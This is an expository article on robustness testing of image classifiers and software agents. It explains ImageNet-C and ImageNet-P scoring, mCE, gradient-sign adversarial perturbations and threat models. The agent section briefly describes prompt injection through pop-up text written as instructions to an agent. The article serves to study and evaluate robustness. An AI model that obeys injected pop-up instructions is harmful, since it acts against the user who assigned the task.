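# Common corruptions and adversarial perturbations in robustness testing, from image classifiers to software agents

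## What corruption tests and adversarial tests measure

A robustness test measures how well a machine-learning system keeps working when something about its input changes. The two main kinds are corruption tests and adversarial tests. In a corruption test, researchers disturb the input in ways that occur in ordinary use, such as blur in a photograph or a pop-up window on a screen, without choosing the disturbance to make the system fail. In an adversarial test, an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, searches for a change that makes a particular system fail. Researchers developed both kinds of test in work on image classifiers and now also apply them to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by operating a desktop computer.

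### Classifiers, corruptions and attacks

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the field's standard benchmark, the list has 1,000 labels, including "toucan" and "pelican". To score a classifier, researchers draw pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its correct label from a test distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, a set of photographs kept out of training) and measure the share for which $f(x) = y$. This share is called the clean score when the images are undisturbed.

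A corruption function $c$ takes an image and returns a disturbed version of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote fifteen such functions for their test set ImageNet-C and gave an everyday cause for most of them. A fast-moving camera produces motion blur, low light produces grainy noise, and ice crystals on a lens produce frost. A toucan in fog is still a toucan, so the correct label stays the same. The fog function also stays the same whichever classifier is under test. (The "perturbations" in the paper's title are mild ordinary changes, such as an image sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and not attacks.)

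An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change that someone computes for a particular classifier. The best-known example comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They added a faint pattern to a photograph that the network GoogLeNet had labelled "panda". The change is invisible to a person, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes in reprinting the picture, but the network's label became "gibbon". The recipe is short:

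$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, so their combined effect is to raise the loss. Random noise of the same size is not coordinated in this way, and networks tolerate it much better.

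### The two measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich set two formulas side by side. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

In words: take each corruption in a set $C$, find the classifier's accuracy on images disturbed in that way, and average the results. The weights in the average should approximate how often each corruption turns up in the world. (The 2019 paper has one bracket out of place; Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, give the formula in the form above.)

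For adversarial robustness, the 2019 paper has

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

The term $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $b$ is a small budget. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any one pixel value; with $p = 2$, it is the straight-line length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the $p = \infty$ budget for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset at 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

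The order of the symbols matters here. In this formula the minimum stands outside the probability, so the adversary first fixes one $\delta$ and then adds it to every image. The usual definition has it the other way round. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the quantity as an expected loss $L$ over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes:

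$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Now the maximum is inside, and the adversary picks a fresh $\delta$ for each image. In terms of accuracy rather than loss, this becomes

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}\big)$$

which Croce and colleagues call robust accuracy. An image counts as correct only if no allowed change breaks it. The related-work discussion in the 2019 paper describes an adversarial image as a clean image plus a distortion crafted to confuse a classifier, which fits this second form better, so the printed formula is probably a slip.

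An adversary who can choose a different change for each image can lower accuracy much further than one who must use the same change on every image. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs correctly, and the adversary has two allowed changes, one that causes an error only on the first photograph and one that causes an error only on the second. Applying the same change to both photographs lowers accuracy to 50%, while choosing a change for each lowers it to zero. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves that choosing per image always lowers accuracy at least as much, because the adversary could still choose the same change every time.

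The gap between shared and per-image attacks was large on real networks. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand a single change applied to every image. Its accuracy was 91.8% under the strongest shared change found, but 17.2% when the attack fitted a change to each image. A second classifier, trained against per-image attacks, scored 86.1% and 45.8%. If only the shared-change results were reported, the first classifier would look nearly safe and would rank above the second.

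A single perturbation applied to every image is still a real threat. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found barely visible patterns that each changed the predicted labels of between 78% and 94% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for each image could use such a pattern. Mummadi and colleagues mention a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to everything the camera records. But "adversarial robustness" without further qualification normally means robustness to perturbations computed separately for each image.

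### Averages, minimums and searches

Suppose a classifier has accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 under fog, blur, noise and frost. With equal weights, its corruption robustness over these four is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. If frost made up only 1% of the conditions the camera encounters, and the other three 33% each, weighting by frequency would raise the average to about 0.79.

The lowest of the four accuracies, 0.2, is the average under a single corruption, frost. Somebody wrote the frost function before looking at this classifier and applied it to all the images alike, so 0.2 is not a worst case or even a rough measure of adversarial robustness. An adversary who could choose among the same four corruptions for each photograph might lower accuracy much further. The error rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%, which add up to 140%, so every photograph could be misclassified under at least one corruption.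 Accuracy against this adversary is somewhere between 0 and 0.2, but the four averages aren't enough to determine where.

A real adversary also has more than four options. ImageNet-C generates its fog with a random procedure, the diamond-square algorithm. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes an attack that uses the same algorithm but optimises its parameters against the classifier, which makes the fog a harder test. Fog can therefore be a common corruption or an adversarial perturbation, depending on how it was chosen, and the image alone may not show which it is.

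The two measures also differ in how researchers can compute them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a decent estimate of an average, but not of a worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would look the same as one that never fails. Finding the worst case takes a search, which can miss it. Researchers cannot compute exact robust accuracy for most networks, so they run the strongest attacks they have and report how many images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower that bound. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be wrong. A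 stronger attack cannot lower a corruption score, because the score covers only the disturbed images in the test.

Some measures fall between average-case and worst-case measures. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires a classifier to withstand all but a small fraction of the allowed changes, rather than every one, on the reasoning that a few rare changes account for much of the drawbacks of full worst-case training. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends replacing the single budget with a curve that shows the share of images still classified correctly as the allowed change grows. The size of the allowed change plays roughly the same role in that curve as severity, the strength setting of a corruption, plays in a corruption test.

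Any robustness test result should appear next to the clean score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) explain why with two hypothetical classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One drops from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on a changed one, and the other drops from 0.90 to 0.76. The second scores higher on the changed test but loses far more. Relative degradation, the loss divided by the clean score, is about 6% for the first and 16% for the second.

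### Threat models and natural shifts

A claim that a classifier is adversarially robust means little unless it specifies what the classifier is robust against. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which, according to Carlini and colleagues, covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to get the toucan labeled as anything else, or as a pelican in particular. In a white-box setting, the adversary knows everything about the network, including its parameters. In a black-box setting, the adversary may only be able to send images and read the outputs. Capabilities are usually limited by a budget such as $b$ on the size of the change, but size isn't always the right limit. For example, someone disguising a malicious program can alter it as much as they like, provided it still does its damage. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*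 (2025) uses the same three headings and tests newer models that take both images and text.

A corruption test has no adversary, so it requires a defensible list of corruptions, with severities and weights, rather than a threat model. Relying on this list is a weakness of its own, because the average score describes only the conditions on it.

Neither family covers everything that can change between training and use. Taori and colleagues call a shift in the data *natural* when a test set contains only unmodified images, and *synthetic* when someone has altered images to test robustness. By this definition, computer-drawn fog and the panda's faint pattern are both synthetic. A natural shift arises when, for example, a second team collects new photographs using the original ImageNet procedure, or when photographs show familiar objects in a wider variety of scenes. These changes have no formula,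 which makes them harder to specify and closer to what a system encounters after release. ImageNet-A is an awkward case because its photographs are unmodified, and therefore natural, but were chosen adversarially from those that one existing network had misclassified.

### From a single image to a desktop task

A classifier gives one answer to one input. An agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, and the standard description of this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop operating system, use it in this form:

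$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R})$$

An agent might be asked to delete the cookies that Amazon's website has left in a browser. The state $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$ is the condition of the whole computer at step $t$, including its open windows, files, settings, and cookies. The agent receives only an observation $o_t \in \mathcal{O}$, typically a screenshot together with the written instruction. The task is "partially observable" because a screenshot leaves out whatever is behind another window or on the disk. The agent then chooses an action $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$, such as a click at the screen position (300, 540) or a keyboard shortcut. The transition function $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$ gives the next state $s_{t+1}$, perhaps with the settings menu open, and the agent receives a new screenshot.

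One complete run of this loop is an episode. It ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a limit, which was 15 steps in the original experiments. The reward $\mathcal{R}$ is computed only then, by a script that inspects the computer to check whether the cookies are gone and returns a number between 0 and 1. The agent's clean score is its average reward over all tasks. OSWorld measures only this clean score because, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) observes, each of the 369 tasks has a fixed starting point, goal and checking script, with no systematic variation.

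The notation helps to locate a disturbance. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, who carry the corruption average over to OSWorld, sort their nine corruptions in this way. A pop-up changes the observation, an accidental touch of the mouse interferes with the transition, and a lost network connection is a fault in the state. (They also use "adversarial robustness" for average behaviour on high-risk tasks such as illegal requests, which is a different quantity from the worst case above.)

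A software agent's wrong click at step 4 changes what it has to deal with at step 5, whereas an image classifier's wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. The agent may also be able to recover, for example by closing a pop-up and carrying on. Fog doesn't change the correct label for a photograph of a toucan, but a dead network connection may leave a task with no correct way to finish, so a tester has to check solvability, meaning that the disturbed task can still be completed. An adversary also has more options against an agent, because it can wait, watch what the agent does, and choose the next disturbance in response. It can also write the text of a pop-up as an instruction to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and the result may look much like an ordinary notification.

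Corruptions and attacks may need separate tests, or they may expose the same underlying weakness, in which case progress on one would bring progress on the other. A corruption suite, which is a fixed collection of disturbances, worked fairly well for photographs but may not be a sound way to test a system that takes actions.

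## How corruption benchmarks for image classifiers began and are scored

Speech recognition had corruption benchmarks almost two decades before image classification did. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers spent more effort on street noise, background chatter and wind than on adversarial audio, because ordinary noise is everywhere and recognisers still made many errors in it. One test collection they cite, Aurora, dates from 2000. Hirsch's *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (2001) describes a later version, in which a recogniser transcribes Wall Street Journal sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary. The noise came from street traffic, train stations, cars, restaurants, airports and "babble" (many people talking at once), according to the Institute for Signal and Information Processing, which worked with the Aurora group.

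Engineers added this noise to clean recordings by computer, at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At −5 decibels, the lowest ratio in an Aurora test on spoken digits, the noise has about three times the power of the speech. The evaluators averaged word error rates over the test conditions and compared the result with a fixed baseline system. The target in the large-vocabulary round was a 25% relative improvement. ImageNet-C also uses everyday disturbances at graded strengths, an average over conditions, and a baseline for comparison.

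Aurora's large-vocabulary training recordings could contain the same six kinds of noise as the test, mixed in at 10 to 20 decibels, so a system could learn to handle them in advance. ImageNet-C, however, was meant to prevent this, for reasons that go back to a handful of image studies from 2016 and 2017.

### From scattered studies to a shared test set

Those studies, which Hendrycks and Dietterich review, concern convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels. Dodge and Karam compared networks with people on images degraded by Gaussian noise and blur. People did better, even after the networks were fine-tuned (trained further) on the same distortions. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on noisy and elastically deformed images.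 They found that fine-tuning on one corruption did not carry over to others, and that people and networks made different kinds of mistakes. Vasiljevic and colleagues reported in 2016 that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur still had trouble with other types, and that fine-tuning on several types could slightly lower its performance.

A network could do well on the distortions it was trained to handle and still be fragile. Without a shared test, researchers could also pick distortions that suited their method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, a July 2018 draft by Hendrycks and Dietterich, proposed a fixed collection. It included ImageNet-C in nearly its final form and a second dataset, Icons-50, with 10,000 icons in 50 classes, drawn in the styles of Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and other companies.

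Icons-50 tested whether classifiers could recognize icons that looked different from those they were trained on. In one experiment, a small residual network (a ResNet, whose layers have shortcut connections around them) trained on every style except Microsoft's labelled 58.3% of the Microsoft icons correctly. When the researchers instead held out one version of icons that existed in several versions, so that the style was familiar, accuracy was 97.2%. Two newer network designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt, did better than ResNets on corruptions but worse on the unseen Microsoft style, with 48.5% and 51.8%. The 2019 paper replaced the draft and dropped Icons-50. Its second dataset is ImageNet-P, which contains mildly perturbed images.

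### How ImageNet-C is built

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which classifiers do not train on. A program applies each of 15 corruption types to them at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the set, or 3.75 million images. The table lists the types by group. The figures in brackets are AlexNet's error rates, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet is a network from 2012 that the benchmark uses as its baseline.

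| Group | Corruption types (AlexNet's error, %) | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6), shot (89.4), impulse (92.3) | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus (82.0), frosted glass (82.6), motion (78.6), zoom (79.8) | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow (86.7), frost (82.7), fog (81.9), brightness (56.5) | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast (85.3), elastic (64.6), pixelation (71.8), JPEG compression (60.7) | Saturation |

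Some types include random variation, so no two photographs get the same fog cloud. The corruptions overlap slightly because the dataset stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Every noisy image, for example, also has a little JPEG damage.

The severities range from barely noticeable to extreme. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. This challenges the premise that a corruption leaves the correct label unchanged. If people can't identify the object either, a wrong answer is little evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

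The 2018 draft ruled out training a network on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 paper only discourages such training and requires researchers to state whether they did it. They may use any other training images, the usual cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the test, such as uniform noise. They can use the four extra corruption types in the table's last column to choose settings. Training on the test corruptions is discouraged because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier copes with corruptions it has not met before, as people cope with a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is.

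Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how developers can improve a proxy metric, such as accuracy under noise as a measure of robustness, while worsening performance on the main task or other properties. They analysed 74 papers that measured an extra property such as robustness. Of these, 62 also tried to improve the metric, but 59 of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use it. ImageNet-C had an explicit rule from the start, although the rule depended on honesty.

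Later users have not always kept the four extra corruptions for tuning separate. Both *SwordBench* and *CORE-STACK+* (2026), which proposes a way of combining several networks, include them when they count 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C. *CORE-STACK+* lists only 18, however, omitting Gaussian blur. Researchers who test on all 19 have none left for tuning, and their averages cover 19 types instead of the original 15.

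### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

ImageNet-P tests whether a classifier changes its answer when an image changes only slightly. For each validation photograph and each of ten perturbations, the dataset has a sequence of more than 30 frames. In eight of the ten, each frame is the previous one with a small change, such as a shift, rotation, tilt or increase in brightness. In the other two, Gaussian noise and shot noise, each frame is the clean image with newly sampled faint noise added.

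The score for one perturbation is the share of steps at which the classifier's label changes. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, there are $m(n-1)$ steps from one frame to the next. If the label changes at $K$ of them, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{K}{m(n-1)}$$

The frames in the noise sequences have no natural order, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean one. ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the photograph changed slightly in scale. Over 30 steps, that comes to between four and five label changes, even though the object remains easy for a person to recognise.

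A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability on a perturbation divided by AlexNet's on the same perturbation. For the scale perturbation, ResNet-18's flip probability is 15.6% and AlexNet's is 23.53%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 15.6 / 23.53, or 66%. The mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. A second measure tracks changes in the order of the classifier's five most likely labels.

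Correct labels do not enter into any of this, and a classifier that called every frame a pelican would have a perfect score. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give a bookkeeping that makes the difference from accuracy exact. Let $h$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong under a disturbance, $r$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $w$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

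$$\text{loss of accuracy} = h - r, \qquad \text{share of changed labels} = h + r + w$$

If adding noise to a hundred images makes a classifier get ten wrong that it had right, get ten right that it had wrong, and switch from one wrong label to another on five more, its accuracy stays the same even though a quarter of its predicted labels change.

Networks rank differently on the two datasets. VGG-19, an older and plainer network, does worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, but its predictions flip less often on ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 66.9% against 72.8%. Results also depend on the stability measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales signals inside a network, made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. Their measure of reshuffling among the top five labels worsened from 78.6 to 80.5, but the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9%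 to 65.1%. They also found that a defence designed against adversarial attacks made predictions more stable on a small-image version of ImageNet-P.

Some more recent work does not need labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests large general-purpose image models by comparing the numerical features a model computes for an image before and after a disturbance such as JPEG compression.

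### From error rates to mCE

The simplest score for ImageNet-C would be the average error rate over all 75 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead adjust for difficulty first, since fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

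The Corruption Error for each corruption is written as a percentage, and AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the unweighted average of the 15 values, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, has a Corruption Error of 80 for Gaussian noise, meaning its error rate is 80% of AlexNet's. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the noisy images, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 71% (0.80 × 88.6). For brightness, ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 57 and AlexNet's error rate is 56.5%, so ResNet-50's error rate is about 32% (0.57 × 56.5). Averaging all 15 of ResNet-50's Corruption Errors gives its published mean Corruption Error (mCE) of 76.7.

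That number is relative to AlexNet's error, though it is easily mistaken for an error rate. Without the division for each corruption, ResNet-50's average error is about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet. *CORE-STACK+* subtracts a method's clean error from its mCE to show how much accuracy the method loses under corruption, which makes sense only if that mCE is a plain average of error rates.

ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, so one would expect ResNet-50 to make fewer mistakes on corrupted images as well. To separate the damage done by corruption from the errors a classifier makes anyway, the second score subtracts the clean error at every severity:

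$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

The 2019 paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but its published values can be reproduced only with them. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, or 47 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45 points, so the ratio is 104%. The average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE, which is 105.0 for ResNet-50.

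| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE of 76.7 means that ResNet-50 makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. The relative mCE of 105.0 means that corruption adds slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness in itself, and that networks often described as superhuman were well below human level. (They did not measure people on ImageNet-C, so the second point leans on the earlier comparisons.)

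Comparing DenseNet-121 with ResNet-50 shows why corruption robustness needs a separate test. DenseNet-121, in which each layer passes its output to many later layers, has a higher error rate on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), so anyone choosing by the standard leaderboard would have picked ResNet-50. But DenseNet-121 does better on corrupted images, with an mCE of 73.4, and it loses less accuracy between clean and corrupted images, with a relative mCE of 92.8.

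Averaging over many corruptions also revealed treatments that helped with some and hurt with others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran images through a denoising program before giving them to ResNet-50, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program removed fine detail, so the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gain on noise. Evening out the images' local contrast lowered the mCE to 74.5, and adding training images repainted in other visual styles lowered it to 69.3.

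### What dividing by AlexNet's errors does

Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight in the average to corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well. One extra percentage point of error raises the Corruption Error by 1.8 points under brightness (1/56.5) but by 1.1 points under impulse noise (1/92.3). Under the definition of corruption robustness, the weights should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, which AlexNet's errors don't measure.

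The effect on the mCE is small. Dividing ResNet-50's average error by AlexNet's gives about 77, close to its mCE of 76.7. The effect on the relative score can be large because the divisor is a difference that may be close to zero. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. It raises the error of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, by about 40 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative Corruption Error of 229. Gaussian noise raises SqueezeNet's error more, by about 53 points, but the relative Corruption Error is only 118.

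The finding that robustness had barely changed also depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Based on the published tables, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points and AlexNet's by about 35. But ResNet-50 started at 76.1% and AlexNet at 56.5%, so ResNet-50 lost about 49% of its accuracy and AlexNet about 63%. By that measure, robustness had improved a good deal. Both calculations are valid, so anyone reporting "relative" robustness needs to state which one they used.

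Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline can be used, and later suites have chosen others, so mCEs from different suites cannot be compared. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides a network's errors by those of a VGG network. On this benchmark, MnasNet has an mCE of 1.85 (185 on the ImageNet-C scale), although its clean accuracy is above 97%.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, shows how much the baseline can affect a result. For each of two question sets, the baseline is the model with the lowest clean accuracy, a different model in each case. On the easier set, MMBench, the baseline gets 14.7% of the clean questions wrong, and the most robust model has mCE values between 56% and 71%, depending on the category of corruption. On the harder set, MMMU-Pro, the baseline gets 68.8% wrong, and all the models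 have values between 85% and 102%. *VLM-RobustBench* attributes this clustering to differences in robustness shrinking on hard reasoning tasks, but part of it is probably due to dividing by a larger baseline error. A gap of one percentage point between two models changes the ratio by almost 7 points when the baseline error is 14.7%, and by 1.5 points when it is 68.8%.

### Successors and current scores

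Other researchers soon applied the method to harder visual tasks. Michaelis and colleagues adapted it to object detection, and Kamann and Rother adapted it to segmentation, where a model has to label every pixel (both cited in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, 2026). In 2022, Kar and colleagues added 3D common corruptions, which take the geometry of the scene into account. Fog can then thicken with distance, whereas the original fog ignores depth.

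Corruption benchmarks have been adapted less directly to text. *uTHCD-C* deals with writing and *VLM-RobustBench* with written questions, but both alter images. For language itself, the closest counterpart to ImageNet-P is the invariance test, in which a tester rewrites a sentence in a way that should not affect the system's answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. Roth and colleagues list this test among the usual proxies for robustness.

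ImageNet-C remains in regular use, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark. The best scores have improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that learns from unlabeled images. The researchers froze the model and trained a single linear layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs to turn its features into class labels. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scores 24.1 under the same procedure. Among models trained on images paired with text, PEcore scores 22.7, SigLIP 2 scores 30.0 and EVA-CLIP scores 33.0.

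DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15% on corrupted images. Its clean error is 11.6%, so corruption adds about 4 percentage points, compared with about 37 for ResNet-50. The absolute loss has therefore fallen, which it did not do from AlexNet to ResNet. But as DenseNet-121 had already shown, a model with lower clean error can still lose more under corruption. SigLIP 2 has a slightly lower clean error than DINOv3, at 10.9%, but by the same estimate corruption adds about 13 points.

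Smaller or less specialised models perform far below this level. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the image-text model CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with 55.0% under brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests small vision transformers that discard part of the image data to save computation. At severity 5, they label about 42% of images correctly on a set of 3D-aware corruptions and about half on another successor, ImageNet-C̄. These figures are plain accuracies, and those from the second paper cover only the highest severity, so they can't be converted into an mCE.

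Researchers disagree about how much of the top models' progress reflects robustness to new conditions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar corruptions, because models now train on huge collections of pictures from the web, where blur, noise and JPEG damage are common. This exposure weakens the rule against training on the test corruptions, even when nobody breaks it deliberately. They searched LAION-400M, one such collection, for the names of the corruptions and easily found photographs that resemble ImageNet-C images. They also compared the statistics of image features and found that LAION was closer to ImageNet-C (a distance of about 40) than to their new test set (about 70).

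The LAION-C test set has six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, overlaid stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Across nine models pre-trained on web images, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness tests. LAION-C therefore separates models that score almost the same on ImageNet-C. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people and 11,400 trials, the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

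The evidence that models improved on ImageNet-C simply because their training data contained similar corruptions is indirect. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of this exposure by training a model on web images with the blurred and noisy ones removed. They also tuned LAION-C's strongest distortions until either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess, so LAION-C would be harder than ImageNet-C even if its distortions were just as common in the training data.

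## The view that corruptions and attacks need separate tests

DINOv3's low error on ImageNet-C means that fifteen kinds of ordinary disturbance rarely make it fail. Researchers who want separate tests hold that a corruption score cannot show whether somebody who searches for a failure would find one. They also argue that the two kinds of test need different methods and different justifications.

### Rare failures and findable failures

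Suppose every photograph has a million possible variants, all equally likely in ordinary use, and a classifier gets exactly one of them wrong, so its average failure rate is one in a million. If it processed 10,000 photographs a day, it would make an error about once every 100 days, and a tester who tried 10,000 random variants would have a 99% chance of seeing no error. But an adversary who finds the bad variant and submits it succeeds every time. An adversary who works through the variants blindly needs about 500,000 attempts on average, which takes less than an hour and a half at 100 attempts a second.

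To put this generally, let $q(x)$ be the share of the variants of photograph $x$ that the classifier gets wrong. Then

$$\text{average failure rate} = \mathbb{E}[q(x)], \qquad \text{failure rate under attack} = \mathbb{P}\big(q(x) > 0\big)$$

A second classifier could label every variant of almost every photograph correctly, but get every variant of one photograph in a million wrong. Its average failure rate would also be one in a million. An adversary who has to start from a given photograph would gain nothing by choosing the variant, so the failure rate under attack would still be one in a million, compared with 100% for the first classifier. Measuring the average more precisely would not distinguish the two classifiers.

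Experiments have found something close to the first case. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe earlier work on a synthetic dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's ordinary error rate was below $10^{-8}$. For photographs, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* found that random distortions had little effect on classifiers, while optimised versions of the same distortions produced confident errors. Optimising the snow distortion made the flakes fainter, but this light snow exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snowfall. Because the position of the flakes can matter more than their number, severity is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

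Robustness to attacks does suggest robustness to corruptions. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, random changes are unlikely to either, and they give this as one reason to run adversarial tests even where nobody expects an attack. However, this holds only for the kinds of changes the adversary was allowed to make. Showing that a classifier withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel does not show that it can handle fog, which changes most pixels by far more.

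The right response to a corruption can also differ from the right response to an attack. Some classifiers can decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. Carlini and colleagues point out that refusing an adversarial image may be acceptable in settings where the system still has to classify an ordinary noisy one. A classifier that refused every unusual input could therefore do very well in an adversarial test but be useless on images taken in heavy snow, and a single score combining both tests would not show this difference.

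### Why each defence needs its own attack

A fixed dataset works well for measuring an average. With 1,000 randomly drawn images and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement on the same images. An adversarial test has no comparable standard error. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was bad. Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

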